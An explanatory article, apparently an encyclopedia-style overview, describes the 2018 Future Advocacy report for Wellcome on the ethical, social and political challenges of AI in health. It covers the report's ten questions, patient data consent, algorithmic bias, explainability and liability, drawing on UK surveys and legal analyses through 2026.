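# The 2018 Future Advocacy and Wellcome report on the ethical, social and political challenges of AI in health

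## What is the report, and how was it made?

*Ethical, Social, and Political Challenges of Artificial Intelligence in Health* is a report that the London think tank Future Advocacy published in April 2018. Matthew Fenech, Nika Strukelj and Olly Buston wrote it for the Wellcome Trust, a British charitable foundation that funds health research. The report covers artificial intelligence (AI) in healthcare and biomedical research. It discusses both current and prospective uses, according to *Ethics, governance and regulation*, a guide from Understanding Patient Data, a British initiative on the use of health records.

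The report was meant to map questions. Yusuke Inoue's Japanese translation of the summary, Future Advocacy's *医療における人工知能に関する倫理、社会、政治的な課題* (2018), lists ten broad questions and 33 narrower ones beneath them, under a heading that describes them as challenges and as points that call for further research. The summary contains no recommendations to ministers, regulators or hospitals. Wellcome explained why it wanted such a list in a later call for grant applications, *Seed Awards in Medical Humanities and Social Science*. It saw a good deal of excitement about AI in medicine and thought that nobody had properly explored what AI in medicine would mean for society.

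Future Advocacy was a think tank and consultancy that worked on more than health. Buston, its founder and chief executive, had been a campaigner. He was a key architect of Make Poverty History, according to *Olly Buston*, a profile in Board Agenda, a magazine for company directors. He also spent seven years as a director of the anti-poverty campaign ONE and was an executive director of the Labour Party, according to another profile, also titled *Olly Buston*, from ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency. He had already written a general report on AI, *An Intelligent Future?*, about how governments could increase its benefits and limit its risks.

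Wellcome has a stake in the subject because much of the research it supports depends on medical data, and so on the public's willingness to let researchers use them. That stake has grown since 2018. In April 2025 the government and Wellcome announced up to £600 million for a Health Data Research Service. The *AI in health prospectus* (2025) from CUHP, a partnership of Cambridge health bodies, describes the service as a platform to join genetic, diagnostic and clinical records across the population.

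### The technology

Most of the health AI discussed in 2018 was machine learning, which is software that finds patterns in example data instead of following rules written by hand. *An Overview of Clinical Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, a bulletin published that year by Canada's Drug Agency, describes the usual procedure. Developers divide their data into two sets. In the first, the training set, a person has marked whether each example contains the thing of interest, such as a tumour. The program adjusts itself until it can tell the two kinds of example apart, and the developers then test it on the second set to see whether what it learned still applies.

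AI had already produced impressive results in narrow tasks. In one study that the Canadian agency cites, a program distinguished melanomas from harmless skin lesions more accurately than the 21 dermatologists who took part. But products were only starting to reach hospitals. In 2017, the US Food and Drug Administration cleared the first machine-learning tool for clinical use, a program that measures the volume of the heart's ventricles on a scan.

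Many such programs are neural networks, which pass their input through many layers of calculations. The program arrives at its settings during training, so no programmer writes down the rule it ends up applying, and there is no rule to look up afterwards. People call such a system a black box because they cannot readily follow its route from input to output. Fenech and Buston (2020), two of the report's three authors, returned to its questions in the review *AI in Cardiac Imaging*, where they give the size of the datasets as a further cause. When the data contain millions of variables, working out how much each one contributed to a result may take more computation than anyone can perform.

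A clinician who cannot see how an opaque program reached a diagnosis has trouble checking it. *Medical students' and faculty members' perceptions and experiences of AI integration*, a more recent review of research on medical education, extends this point to patients and regulators. Explainability is how far someone can account for a system's output in terms that a given person can use. An engineer may want to know how the whole model works, while a patient wants to know why it put her in a high-risk group, and an account that satisfies one may be useless to the other.

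### Britain in early 2018

By the time the report came out in 2018, the government's industrial strategy for the life sciences and its review of the British AI industry had both promoted AI in healthcare. Ministers had promised £9 million for a new Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, and the Nuffield Foundation, a charity that funds social research, had opened the Ada Lovelace Institute to promote the ethical use of data.

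The think tank Reform had its own report on AI in the National Health Service (NHS), *Thinking on its own*. The report argued that AI could help the NHS predict illness, improve diagnosis and cut administrative work, but that the service was not ready for it because too many records were on paper, hospital computer systems could not exchange data, and patients did not much trust the NHS with their information. *Thinking on its own* ended with 16 recommendations, most of them addressed to named public bodies.

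In mid-April, the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence published *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?* The committee had taken 223 pieces of written evidence and held 22 oral sessions, and it made 74 recommendations. *AI in healthcare* (Raza, 2018), written for the PHG Foundation, a health policy body that had given evidence to the committee, highlights the chapter on health. The committee described NHS data as a unique source of value for the nation and wanted the NHS to recoup that value when it shared the data. It called for a national framework for sharing that gave patients the right to opt out. It also considered it fundamental that people be able to understand the decisions of any AI system that could have a substantial effect on someone's life.

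A briefing from the following month, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in healthcare and research*, lists the Future Advocacy report alongside those of Reform and the Lords. They are different kinds of document. On some of the same subjects, Reform made recommendations while Fenech, Strukelj and Buston posed questions. Reform wanted the medicines regulator to demand access to a program's training data before certifying it, and to design a framework for detecting bias in those data. Fenech, Strukelj and Buston asked how anyone should check that training data are complete and unbiased, and what to do if they are not. They also asked who is responsible when an algorithm makes an error, whereas Reform held that technology companies should be accountable for failures on the same terms as makers of drugs and devices.

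Reform's approach was clearly more useful to a hospital deciding whether to buy a product. But a recommendation to test for bias is useful only if someone knows how to do it, and Wellcome, as a research funder, wanted to identify what nobody yet knew.

### Interviews, focus groups and a poll

According to Fenech and Buston, who both conducted the research, Future Advocacy identified the ten sets of questions by interviewing expert clinicians, technologists and ethicists and holding focus groups with patients. It also commissioned an opinion poll, with a sample chosen to represent the UK's adult population, that asked, among other things, which medical tasks people would let AI perform. The University of Edinburgh records that one of its researchers contributed to the report in April 2018, but does not specify whether that person gave an interview, advised or commented on a draft.

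The number of participants is hard to establish because Fenech and Buston do not say how many interviews or focus groups there were. They also do not say when these took place or how they chose the participants, and neither Wellcome's funding call nor the Edinburgh record includes these details. The Academy of Medical Royal Colleges gives more detail in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, which came out of a similar exercise for NHS Digital. The interviews for that report took place over the spring and summer of 2018 and the two focus groups in July, and the Academy names the people it consulted.

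These details affect how far readers can rely on the list of questions. Hospital specialists might focus on scans and diagnosis, while family doctors might talk about access to appointments. Patients who volunteer to discuss AI may be more interested in technology, or more suspicious of it, than patients in general.

It is also not entirely clear how the Future Advocacy report divided up the field. Canada's Drug Agency sorts the expected effects of AI into five areas: process optimisation, preclinical research, clinical pathways, patient-facing applications and population-level applications. It credits this list to both the Future Advocacy report and a 2017 report by a Canadian Senate committee. The Future Advocacy report seems the more likely source, because the Senate committee also covered robotics and 3D printing, but the citation doesn't confirm this.

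Whoever devised the scheme, other publications of the time supply an example for each heading:

- Process optimisation: virtual assistants that take administrative work off medical staff, which Reform hoped for.
- Preclinical research: the search for new drugs, one of the benefits that Raza lists.
- Clinical pathways: software that examines a brain scan and alerts a specialist to a possible stroke, which American regulators allowed onto the market in 2018.
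- Patient-facing applications: a phone application with which people scan their own skin for suspicious marks and send the pictures to a dermatologist.
- Population-level applications: predicting which groups are at risk of illness, so that the NHS can direct treatment to them.

### The ten questions

The table gives the ten questions in wording close to the original, with the number of narrower questions that the authors placed under each.

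| | Question | Narrower questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What effect will AI have on human relationships in health and care? | 6 |
| 2 | How is the use, storage and sharing of medical data impacted by AI? | 4 |
| 3 | What are the implications of issues around algorithmic transparency and explainability on health? | 4 |
| 4 | Will these technologies help eradicate or exacerbate existing health inequalities? | 2 |
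| 5 | What is the difference between an algorithmic decision and a human decision? | 4 |
| 6 | What do patients and the wider public want from AI and related technologies? | 4 |
| 7 | How should these technologies be regulated? | 4 |
| 8 | Should we always use new information just because these technologies could give us access to it? | 2 |
| 9 | What makes algorithms, and the entities that create them, trustworthy? | 0 |
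| 10 | What are the implications when public and private sector organisations collaborate to develop these tools? | 3 |

Some headings are broader than they look. Three of the four narrower questions under the fifth are about mistakes, although the heading sounds philosophical: how human and algorithmic errors differ, how patients should respond to an algorithm's error, and who is responsible for it. The ninth, on trustworthiness, has no narrower questions. The number of narrower questions under a heading is not a measure of its importance. Health inequality has two and relationships have six, perhaps only because a hospital has more kinds of relationships to ask about.

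Interviews and focus groups are a sensible way to draw up a list like this, because they bring out what informed people worry about and why, including worries that a questionnaire writer would not have thought to include. The Lords committee, working from its own evidence, also took up public trust, unrepresentative data, the intelligibility of decisions and the value of NHS records, all of which are covered by the ten questions. This overlap suggests that the list reflects informed opinion in Britain at the time rather than the preoccupations of a few interviewees, although it would be weaker evidence if both inquiries drew on the same experts.

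Such a method cannot establish how common or serious a problem is. One of the narrower questions under the first heading is how using AI to learn about one's own symptoms would differ from looking them up before asking a clinician. This was clearly worth asking in 2018, but measuring the effect required a survey. King's College London's *Use of AI in healthcare*, a 2026 study of UK adults, found that 21% of those who had turned to AI for health advice reported deciding against professional help because of something a chatbot had told them, though this figure does not show how many of them needed a doctor.

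Future Advocacy's poll only partly addresses this difficulty, because it measured how many people hold an attitude, not how often a harm occurs. The same is true of a *Nature* survey cited in Wellcome's *How AI is reshaping health research*, in which 69% of 1,600 researchers said that AI tools can lead people to rely on patterns without understanding them. The worry is therefore widespread among scientists, but measuring how often it comes true, and how much damage it does, requires studies of the tools in use.

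### The 2020 review

Fenech and Buston published their review in a cardiovascular medicine journal in April 2020. They considered in order how each of the ten questions had changed since the report, paying particular attention to heart scans. Their discussion of each question is brief, but it is useful evidence of how quickly some of the issues had changed. For example, they had thought that new bodies overseeing AI might clash with the established health regulators, but by 2020 they reported that this had not happened.

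In the review, two people are also assessing progress on their own agenda, and one of them, Fenech, had changed employer. They declare that Fenech worked from 1 September 2019 for Ada Health, which develops AI tools for health. The job began well over a year after the report appeared, so it gives no reason to doubt the ten questions. But it overlapped with the writing of the review, which describes an Australian and New Zealand consultation, due to close on 29 November 2019, as still open.

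This matters where the authors discuss rules that would bind companies like Ada. They prefer explanation requirements that vary with a tool's risk over a blanket demand for full explainability, and they call developers' fears for their intellectual property legitimate. Future Advocacy had also contributed to some of the government guidance that the review describes. Readers can check the authors' facts against the references, but outsiders' judgement is worth more on how well Britain had answered the authors' questions by 2020.

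## What did it ask about patients, their data and health inequality?

Five of the ten questions are about patients: how AI changes their dealings with clinicians, who may use their records, whether AI serves some groups worse than others, what patients want from it, and what it predicts about them. Future Advocacy placed 18 of its 33 sub-questions under these five.

### Relationships

Fenech and Buston describe an AI tool as a "third party" to the consultation between patient and clinician. The first three sub-questions concern how the tool affects relations between patients and clinicians, relations among clinicians, and the way clinicians divide up their work. The awkward case is when the doctor recommends one thing and the program another. For King's College London's *The use of AI in UK healthcare* (2026), the polling firm Focaldata asked 2,093 UK adults between 24 and 30 March 2026 what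 they would want if an AI system approved by the NHS disagreed with their doctor's diagnosis. In response, 55% said they would want a second doctor to review it and 26% would leave the decision to their own doctor. Only 7% would follow the AI, even with evidence that it was more accurate in that type of case.

Most people would therefore respond to a machine's objection by calling in another human, which takes up some of the time AI is supposed to save. Fenech and Buston already doubted that AI would save time. They noted that people hoped delegating tasks to algorithms would leave clinicians more time for patients, but that earlier technologies had often added to clinicians' workload.

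So far, few British patients have been in this position. King's College London cites a 2025 survey in which 28% of GPs said they used AI in their clinical practice, including for administration, and 8% said they used it for clinical decisions. Members of the public typically guessed that 39% of GPs used it for clinical decisions.

Another sub-question is whether relying on programs that learn from measurable data means missing what can't be measured. For example, medical records include blood pressure readings but usually not a patient's hesitation before saying that everything is fine at home, so a program trained on those records cannot learn that the hesitation matters. If clinicians come to rely on the program, they may stop looking for such hesitation.

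AI can use more patient information now than it could in 2018. Around 80% of patient data is in no standard format, according to the House of Lords Library (2026), and much of it consists of notes and letters that older software could do little with. Language models can process these, and other tools write summaries of appointments from audio. But they are still limited to what somebody wrote down or a microphone picked up. In the King's sample, 49% expected AI to worsen patients' personal relationships with clinicians over the next ten years, while 22% expected it to improve them.

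### Chatbots before, or instead of, the doctor

Future Advocacy asked how using AI would differ from looking up one's symptoms, which at the time meant using a search engine that returned pages written for everybody. Using a chatbot is much closer to a consultation, because it responds to the person's own description, takes follow-up questions and tends to give one answer.

In the King's College London survey, 15% of all respondents had used a chatbot for health advice instead of contacting a GP or another NHS service, and 25% had used one in addition. Among the 1,498 people who had used a chatbot for any purpose, the 15% figure rises to 21%. Chatbots had put a separate group off seeking professional help. This group made up 21% of the 866 respondents who had used AI for health advice, which is about 180 people, or roughly 9% of the whole sample.

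Some of them were surely right to stay at home. Of the 866, 39% said a main reason they used a chatbot was that they weren't sure their concern was serious enough for a GP, and 76% said a chatbot had at some point encouraged them to see a professional. A quarter said they were waiting too long for NHS services, so without a chatbot they may have had no advice at all.

The survey has two weaknesses as an answer to the 2018 question. Focaldata recruited respondents through online panels, which probably inflates the figures for chatbot use. The survey also did not ask how many people had decided against seeing a doctor because of an online search. Chatbots have clearly replaced some contact with the NHS, but without that comparison these figures don't show whether they are a worse substitute than an ordinary search.

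The last sub-question on relationships is where humans should stay involved as AI becomes more autonomous. King's asked people when they would accept AI decisions about their care that no professional had reviewed, and 36% said never. Another 27% would accept them for minor or non-urgent conditions, and 23% would once AI had proved as accurate as professionals.

### Consent from millions of people

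Medical AI programs learn from people's records. Researchers ordinarily explain a study to each participant and ask for agreement, but Fenech and Buston give two reasons why this doesn't work for such programs. A dataset may cover millions of people, too many to ask individually, and researchers cannot always say in advance what they will find. Google and its sister company Verily built a program that could tell a person's sex from a photograph of the retina, a use nobody could have described to patients when photographing their eyes.

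In the relevant sub-question, the report assumes this failure and asks which alternative is most ethical. One candidate is broad consent, in which people agree once to a general category of future research. Others are opt-out and presumed consent, which both treat silence as agreement. Consent is only one of several lawful grounds for using personal data under European data protection law, so an organisation can comply with the law and still face this ethical question.

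England lets patients opt out of the use of their confidential information for research and planning, and 5.69% had done so in July 2026, according to the House of Lords Library. Not opting out doesn't imply approval, because people cannot refuse a use they have never heard of. Understanding Patient Data's *A State of the Nation* (2026) cites a survey of 7,100 people in which 61% knew very little or nothing about what the NHS does with data.

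Understanding Patient Data also polled 1,279 people in 2026 and reports that 89% are comfortable with the use of their health data. This total is generous because it adds the 40% who are simply comfortable to the 49% who say it depends on the situation. Confidence that the NHS has strong protections fell from 58% in July 2025 to 52% in May 2026.

People's comfort with their data being used to train AI depends partly on whether the data could identify them. King's told half its sample that it would not, and 40% of them were comfortable with this use while 36% were not. Among the other half, whose data could identify them, 33% were comfortable and 47% were not.

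A dispute over an AI model trained on the records of 57 million people shows why. The campaign group medConfidential argues in *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) that the project bypassed patients' choices, that the supposedly de-identified records were still personal data, and that a large model may contain patient data that nobody can check for. It proposes that researchers test such models inside a secure environment and release only the findings, such as which patients do better on a particular drug. This is one side's account of a project that is now on hold. But its point about models is serious for any opt-out, because when a patient objects, removing her record's influence from a model that has already learned from it is much harder than removing the record from a hospital database.

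### The Health Data Research Service

The Health Data Research Service is Britain's largest current attempt to make records available for research. The OECD's *UK Health Data Research Service (HDRS)* (2026) describes it as a government-owned company. Wellcome is providing £100 million of the service's funding. Wellcome will also host the service on the Wellcome Genome Campus in Cambridgeshire, according to its *National data service will simplify access to health data for research*.

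Approved researchers will apply through a single route and analyse de-identified records inside secure computer systems, without taking copies away. The records will stay with the bodies that hold them now. There is good reason for this caution, because two earlier schemes, care.data and General Practice Data for Planning and Research, stopped after public concern. ABPI's *Pharmaceutical industry priorities for the Health Data Research Service* (2026) recounts this history and cites a 2026 analysis for Wellcome, which warned that centralising the data had "repeatedly failed". The ABPI, which represents drug companies, supports leaving the data where they are but wants controlled exports for purposes such as submissions to medicines regulators.

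Reports of the service's progress are inconsistent. BioCentury's *HDRS launches as a single front door to U.K. health data* (2026) dated the launch to July, while the House of Lords Library wrote that summer that the first elements were due by the end of the year. HDRS's *Connecting data to accelerate research into cutting-edge treatments* (2026), dated 6 December, announced £7.2 million for eleven projects and described the service as still being built. The July launch therefore seems to have been of the organisation rather than the finished service.

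Keeping data in secure systems helps protect it from being stolen or sold. UK Biobank holds data on 500,000 research volunteers, and in April 2026 data that approved researchers had downloaded appeared for sale online. The volunteers' agreement to take part did not prevent this, but a ban on downloads might have. Secure systems do not settle the question of consent, however, because patients may object to how their records are used even if nobody steals them.

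Future Advocacy also asked whether patients who supply data should share in the benefits, or whether it is enough that nobody exploits them. A personal right to benefit would be hard to honour. For example, one of the eleven projects, led by Leeds Teaching Hospitals, combines tissue from 1,500 bowel cancer cases with clinical and genetic information, and patients who have already died of the disease cannot benefit from it. But protection from exploitation seems too little if a developer could still build a tool from one hospital's scans and then charge more for it than that hospital can afford.

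The public appears to want something in between. After reviewing more than 100 British sources, Understanding Patient Data concluded that people are more willing to support a use of data when they can see that it clearly benefits patients, the NHS or society, and less willing when the gains seem to go mainly to private interests. On this view, a project should benefit patients as a group but need not help the particular people whose records it used.

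### How cost came to stand in for need

The two sub-questions on inequality are whether AI will leave some groups out, and whether it will make much difference to unequal access and outcomes at all. The best-known evidence came a year after the report. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied a program that American health systems used to select patients for extra care, which was meant to go to those with the greatest health needs. Need is difficult to measure, so the program predicted how much each patient would cost instead. Costs are on record for everyone with an insurer, and sick people generally cost more.

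Using cost to measure need fails when equally sick people do not receive equal care. Suppose two patients have equally severe diabetes and heart disease. One sees her doctors regularly and costs $10,000 a year. The other lives far from a clinic, cannot easily take time off work or has reason to distrust doctors, and costs $7,000. A program that predicted both bills perfectly would rank the second patient as needing less care.

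In the United States, the health system spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same level of illness, so Black patients had to be significantly sicker to get the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that correcting the disparity would raise the Black share of patients who received extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The program did not use race as an input, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. This case shows a gap in the 2018 list. One of the sub-questions on data is how to check that training data are complete and unbiased, but the bias would have remained even if every bill had been correct, because the developers' mistake was in what they chose to predict. When the researchers had a program predict both illness and cost, most of the bias disappeared.

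The NHS does not bill most patients, but its records show who used a service rather than who needed it. A developer who treated past appointments or admissions as a measure of need could repeat the American error.

Groups can also be missing from the data. Fenech and Buston point out that advanced heart scans take place mostly in richer countries, and there mostly in specialist or high-volume centres, so the scans used to train programs include fewer poor patients. One of the new HDRS projects, led by University College London, will link 750,000 NHS heart scans to patients' wider records to study which groups are most at risk. Linking the records may help researchers see who is under-represented, but it won't make the scans themselves more representative.

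Recent British surveys mostly cover access and expectations. In the King's College London survey, 92% of people aged 25 to 34 had used a chatbot, against 46% of those aged 65 and over, who tend to need the most healthcare. A service that patients reach mainly through a chatbot would therefore suit younger people better. When asked about the next ten years, 35% expected AI to make treatment fairer across ethnic groups, 16% expected it to make treatment less fair, and 39% expected no difference. Such opinions cannot reveal a bias like the American one, which no individual patient could have noticed and which researchers found only by comparing the scores of thousands of patients with their illnesses.

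Among men, 49% were comfortable with their records being used to train AI if the data would not identify them, compared with 32% of women. If more women than men opted out as a result, the datasets would represent women less well, so respecting people's choices about data can make the data less fair.

### What the public wants

Fenech and Buston report that in Future Advocacy's own poll, 45% agreed that AI should help to diagnose disease. Only 17% agreed that it should take on other tasks of doctors and nurses, such as breaking bad news, and 63% said it should not. The example may have influenced the answers. Some people who objected to a machine breaking bad news might have accepted one booking a scan, but the question did not separate these tasks.

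The closest recent figure is from the King's College London survey, in which 37% supported and 38% opposed the NHS using AI to help professionals with clinical decisions. This can't be read as a fall from the 45% in 2018 because the questions were different. The 2018 question was about helping to diagnose disease, while the King's question included decisions about treatment and offered a neutral answer, which 23% chose.

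Other polls covered different questions. In Ipsos' *Health AI polling* (2025), a survey of 1,100 adults in Great Britain aged 16 to 75, people were more positive than negative about AI's likely effect on the time it takes to diagnose disease. This is a forecast, and someone can expect faster diagnosis and still object to using AI for it. In a Royal College of Radiologists poll of 1,021 adults, 22% would back AI in place of specialists and only 5% backed AI with no human input, according to the news story *Most Brits do not want AI to replace doctors, poll finds*.

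The distinction people drew in 2018 between technical and personal tasks seems to have lasted. King's asked whom people would trust more to get the right outcome, a doctor or an AI system. For psychological therapy, 78% chose the doctor and 5% the AI. For detecting skin cancer from photographs, 51% chose the doctor and 17% the AI. Trust in the doctor to predict which patients are most at risk of a stroke fell from 58% to 45% when the question placed the doctor at the end of a long and busy shift.

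Future Advocacy also asked how far patients and the wider public differ. King's compared people by their experience of chatbots in consultations, not by whether they were ill. Of the 171 respondents who said a clinician had used a chatbot in a consultation with them, 54% were comfortable with it, while 24% of the other respondents thought they would be. Familiarity may reassure people, or clinicians may be using chatbots mainly with patients they expect not to mind.

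The remaining sub-question is how to talk to people about these issues. Understanding Patient Data estimates that stories about the risks of health data reach audiences 110 times larger than stories about the benefits, and advises organisations to address the risks directly instead of relying on good news to offset them. Who delivers the message also matters, as 69% of people trust their GP practice with their data and 34% trust the national government.

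For each of four uses of AI in care, between 58% and 63% of the King's College London sample said the NHS should tell patients in advance and let them opt out. The NHS has no duty to let them opt out. The existing opt-out covers only research and planning, so a patient who has used it may still have her X-ray read by an AI tool.

### Predictions and profiles

The eighth question is whether to use new information simply because AI makes it available. Its first sub-question is how a growing number of health predictions will affect patients and clinicians, and part of the answer can be calculated. Suppose that 10 people in every 1,000 will develop a certain disease. A program correctly flags 9 of them, but it also flags 5% of the other 990, or about 50 people. Of the roughly 59 people who receive a warning, only 9 will become ill. The other 50 will have worried unnecessarily and taken up doctors'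 time.

Deciding what to do is harder when a prediction is right but no treatment exists. A person who knows she will probably develop dementia can arrange her money and care while she is able to. She may also spend ten healthy years in dread, and her children may learn about their own risk without having asked to. The case for telling her becomes stronger as treatment improves. HDRS is funding work to detect dementia risk earlier because brain damage can begin a decade or more before symptoms, and it considers that early stage the time when treatment and lifestyle changes are most likely to help.

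Research complicates the choice because records are linked partly to find people for clinical trials, and inviting someone to a trial for people at high risk of a disease tells her that she may be one of them. Whoever designs the recruitment therefore has to decide whether to ask people first if they want to know. Polls are a poor guide here because most respondents will never have thought about the question. The Ada Lovelace Institute and Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Predicting The future of health*, which deals with genetic prediction, drew on a deliberative exercise with members of the public as well as consultation with experts.

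The other sub-question concerns profiling, which sorts people by what an algorithm infers about them. The American care-needs score was one such profile. A patient with a low score might never learn that anyone had considered her for extra help, and so could not dispute the score. The error could also grow over time, because a patient who receives less care costs less, and lower costs this year tend to lower next year's score.

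Profiles can also cause harm outside medicine. Fenech and Buston give the example of insurers setting patients' premiums using data the patients donated for research. They also note that the American privacy rule for health records does not cover non-health information that can be used to infer a person's health. This gap bears on another of the 2018 sub-questions, how medical data differ from other personal data. If a program can infer an illness from shopping or phone records, a law that protects only medical files will not keep that illness private.

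## What did it ask about explanation, error, regulation and companies?

The other five questions are about the programs themselves, and the companies and regulators responsible for them.

### When a black box is acceptable

The report asks whether a black box is acceptable if it improves patients' health, and whether doctors would be obliged to use one that outperformed them. The argument for a duty is that refusing to use it would harm patients. If, of every 1,000 people whose scans show a cancer, radiologists find 850 and an opaque program finds 900 with no more false alarms, a hospital that rejects the program because nobody can explain it will miss 50 more cancers. Most patients would rather have the diagnosis than the explanation. Doctors have made this trade before, prescribing aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain.

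Fenech and Buston add that the human brain is itself a black box, because people tend to construct reasons for their decisions afterwards. They also give the main reply, that a patient can question a doctor. A radiologist who dismisses a shadow on a lung scan might say she took it for an old tuberculosis scar. If the patient answers that he has never had tuberculosis, they have found a mistake, whether or not she described her own reasoning accurately.

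This reply covers only some mistakes. If the radiologist failed to notice the shadow, she has no reason to give. The difference has also narrowed since 2018, because a patient can now question a chatbot at length, although its answers may be rationalisations too.

A better reason for caution is that 900 in 1,000 is an average. The program may do worse than radiologists on patients unlike those in its training data, and a doctor who doesn't know how it works may not realise that her patient is one of them. With separate test results for each group of patients, she could see the risk without knowing how the program works. There is therefore a good case for using an opaque program if someone has tested it thoroughly on the relevant patients, but an overall score alone is weak support.

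English law may already contain a limited form of the duty. In summer 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group, published a statement on how existing law applies to harm from AI. The taskforce concluded that professionals may be liable for failing to use AI when a competent member of their profession would have used it, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*. A radiologist could therefore probably ignore an excellent program without being liable, as long as most other radiologists also ignored it.

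Another sub-question is whether expert systems, which apply rules written by specialists, or programs that stay fixed after training suit medicine better. A doctor can read an expert system's rules, which makes it a good choice for checking whether two drugs interact, but nobody has managed to write adequate rules for recognising a melanoma. Fixing a neural network assures the regulator that hospitals are using the version it assessed, but doesn't make the network any easier to understand.

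### What an explanation should contain

Fenech and Buston distinguish the model-centred explanation that engineers want, which is a complete account of how the model works, from the subject-centred explanation that patients want. A subject-centred explanation covers only what matters to the person the decision is about, such as which part of her scan looked suspicious and what else it could be.

The report also asks whether software that makes algorithms "explainable" would solve the black-box problem. Some imaging tools colour the part of a scan that most influenced the result. A radiologist can use the colouring to check a suspected tumour, but it doesn't show why that patch looked suspicious, and it is little help when the tool has missed a tumour elsewhere. Such software can therefore answer some people's questions even though the model remains a black box.

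The report proposed that explanation requirements vary with risk and be strictest for high-risk tools used on vulnerable groups. Whatever the risk, it said, developers and health services should make it absolutely clear to patients when an algorithm is supporting or making a decision.

The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare has provided recent evidence on what the public wants. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates drugs and medical devices in the UK, set up this independent advisory body in September 2025. The MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) describes workshops with 78 members of the public in Cardiff, Milton Keynes and York. Participants' top priority was accuracy, which favours the argument from outcomes, but they also considered human oversight a critical condition for using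 AI.

Patients told the Commission that they want to know when AI is used in their care, and the Commission recommended a "proportionate" way of informing them. This may be weaker than the rule Fenech and Buston wanted, since it could allow minor uses to go undisclosed. But it makes some sense, because patients who get a notice about every piece of scheduling software may stop reading the notices that matter.

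### Who answers for a missed tumour

Suppose a program examines a woman's chest scan and finds nothing. Eight months later a doctor discovers a tumour that was visible on the scan, and by then it has spread.

The report asks whether a program's errors differ from human errors in degree or in kind. One difference in kind seems to be that a program repeats its errors wherever it is used. If it can't detect tumours behind the collarbone, it will miss them in every hospital that uses it, whereas radiologists' mistakes vary with the person, the hour and the workload. But once the manufacturer finds the fault, it can correct every copy of the program.

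The report also asks whose judgement should prevail when the human and the program disagree. The answer depends on which kind of mistake is worse. If a hospital investigated whenever either one flagged a possible cancer, it would find more tumours but also perform biopsies on more healthy people.

If the program only advised, a radiologist also read the woman's scan. Fenech and Buston thought it reasonable that the clinician would ultimately be liable, because manufacturers describe most such tools as aids and these descriptions affect how the tools are regulated. This is hard on a radiologist who looked less carefully because the program had found nothing. They listed such complacency among the risks that regulation and training had largely failed to address.

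If a program reads a scan without a radiologist, any misreading is the program's. Fenech and Buston argued that liability should shift towards the manufacturer as a tool becomes more autonomous, provided that the clinician can prove she used it exactly as intended. A clinician who used a program designed for adults on a child, for example, could not prove this.

The report asks what duty of care developers have. The Taskforce thinks the ordinary law of negligence can deal with AI, and that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for harm they could not have foreseen. A company whose general chatbot a hospital used to read scans would have a better defence than the maker of a scan-reading tool, who can easily foresee what happens when the tool misses a tumour.

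A hospital's position is clearer than in 2020, when Fenech and Buston wrote that a hospital might have a duty to deploy an AI tool appropriately. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), a law firm's summary of the final statement, explains that a hospital cannot be vicariously liable for a program, because the program is not a legal person. But hospitals have a duty to treat patients safely that they cannot delegate. If an AI tool causes harm covered by this duty, the hospital is likely to be liable even if it was not negligent in allowing the tool's use.

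The hospital is therefore probably the easiest party for the woman with the missed tumour to sue, even if the program acted alone. The hospital could then try to recover the money from the developer. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), another law firm's analysis, mentions two routes: a contract in which the developer has agreed to cover such losses, or a claim under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978. But the Taskforce's statement does not bind the courts, and they have not yet tested its reasoning.

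### Proving that the program caused the harm

Whoever she sues, the woman must prove on the balance of probabilities that someone's fault caused her injury. As in any claim about a late diagnosis, she has to show that earlier treatment would have helped. If the tool is opaque, it is also harder to prove why it missed the tumour. Her lawyer can ask a radiologist what they looked at and why they dismissed it. A program's miss might be due to poor training data, an unsuitable scanner or a tumour too faint for any tool to detect. The manufacturer holds most of the evidence, and even its engineers may not be able to tell which explanation is right.

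The Taskforce accepted that opacity could make causation hard to prove but considered the problems "neither more severe nor different in kind" than those in other fields. It pointed to the principle of material contribution. When several parties have each breached a duty and contributed to a single harm, a claimant may only have to prove that a party's breach materially contributed to the harm, not that the harm would have been avoided without it. This could help a patient harmed by both a careless hospital and a faulty program. But she would still have to prove each breach, and an opaque program makes a breach by the manufacturer hard to prove.

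Fenech and Buston suggested another approach, *res ipsa loquitur*, which they translate as "the facts speak for themselves". The court would start from a presumption against the manufacturer, which the manufacturer would have to rebut. This would help the patient, who doesn't have the manufacturer's training records and test results. They noted that claimants had used the approach successfully when machinery caused harm.

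The presumption is harder to apply to a missed tumour, though. When a surgeon leaves a swab inside a patient, the court can infer that somebody was careless. Good radiologists and good programs both miss some tumours, so a single miss is much weaker evidence of carelessness. The presumption would work best for a large, obvious tumour, unless Parliament or the courts extended it to cases where carelessness is less evident. The European Union proposed a separate directive on AI liability but dropped it.

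Lawyers and health leaders differ on how much of this is settled. The Taskforce thinks English law is already flexible enough, but members of the National AI Commission agreed at their second meeting, according to the minutes, that unclear liability was a significant blocker to adoption. Both may be right, since legal principles that no court has yet applied to a medical AI tool offer a hospital manager little reassurance.

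HTN, a health technology news site, reports in *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* that the Commission wants contracts between manufacturers and healthcare providers to set out each side's risk controls, partly so that responsibility doesn't all fall on frontline staff. The Commission also wants the health department to bring organisations together to ensure that patients have redress when care falls below a reasonable standard. The 2018 report had asked how patients should respond to an algorithm's error. At present they can complain or sue, but only if they learn that an algorithm was involved.

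### Regulators old and new

The 2018 report suggested that regulators might clash, but this had not happened by 2020 because new AI bodies, such as the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and the EU's High Level Expert Group, had left health to the established regulators. In Britain, the MHRA has since extended its role, and its strategy for 2030 includes a Centre for AI and Digital Health, according to *UK Regulator MHRA Takes AI and MedTech Agenda to AdvaMed 2026* (2026).

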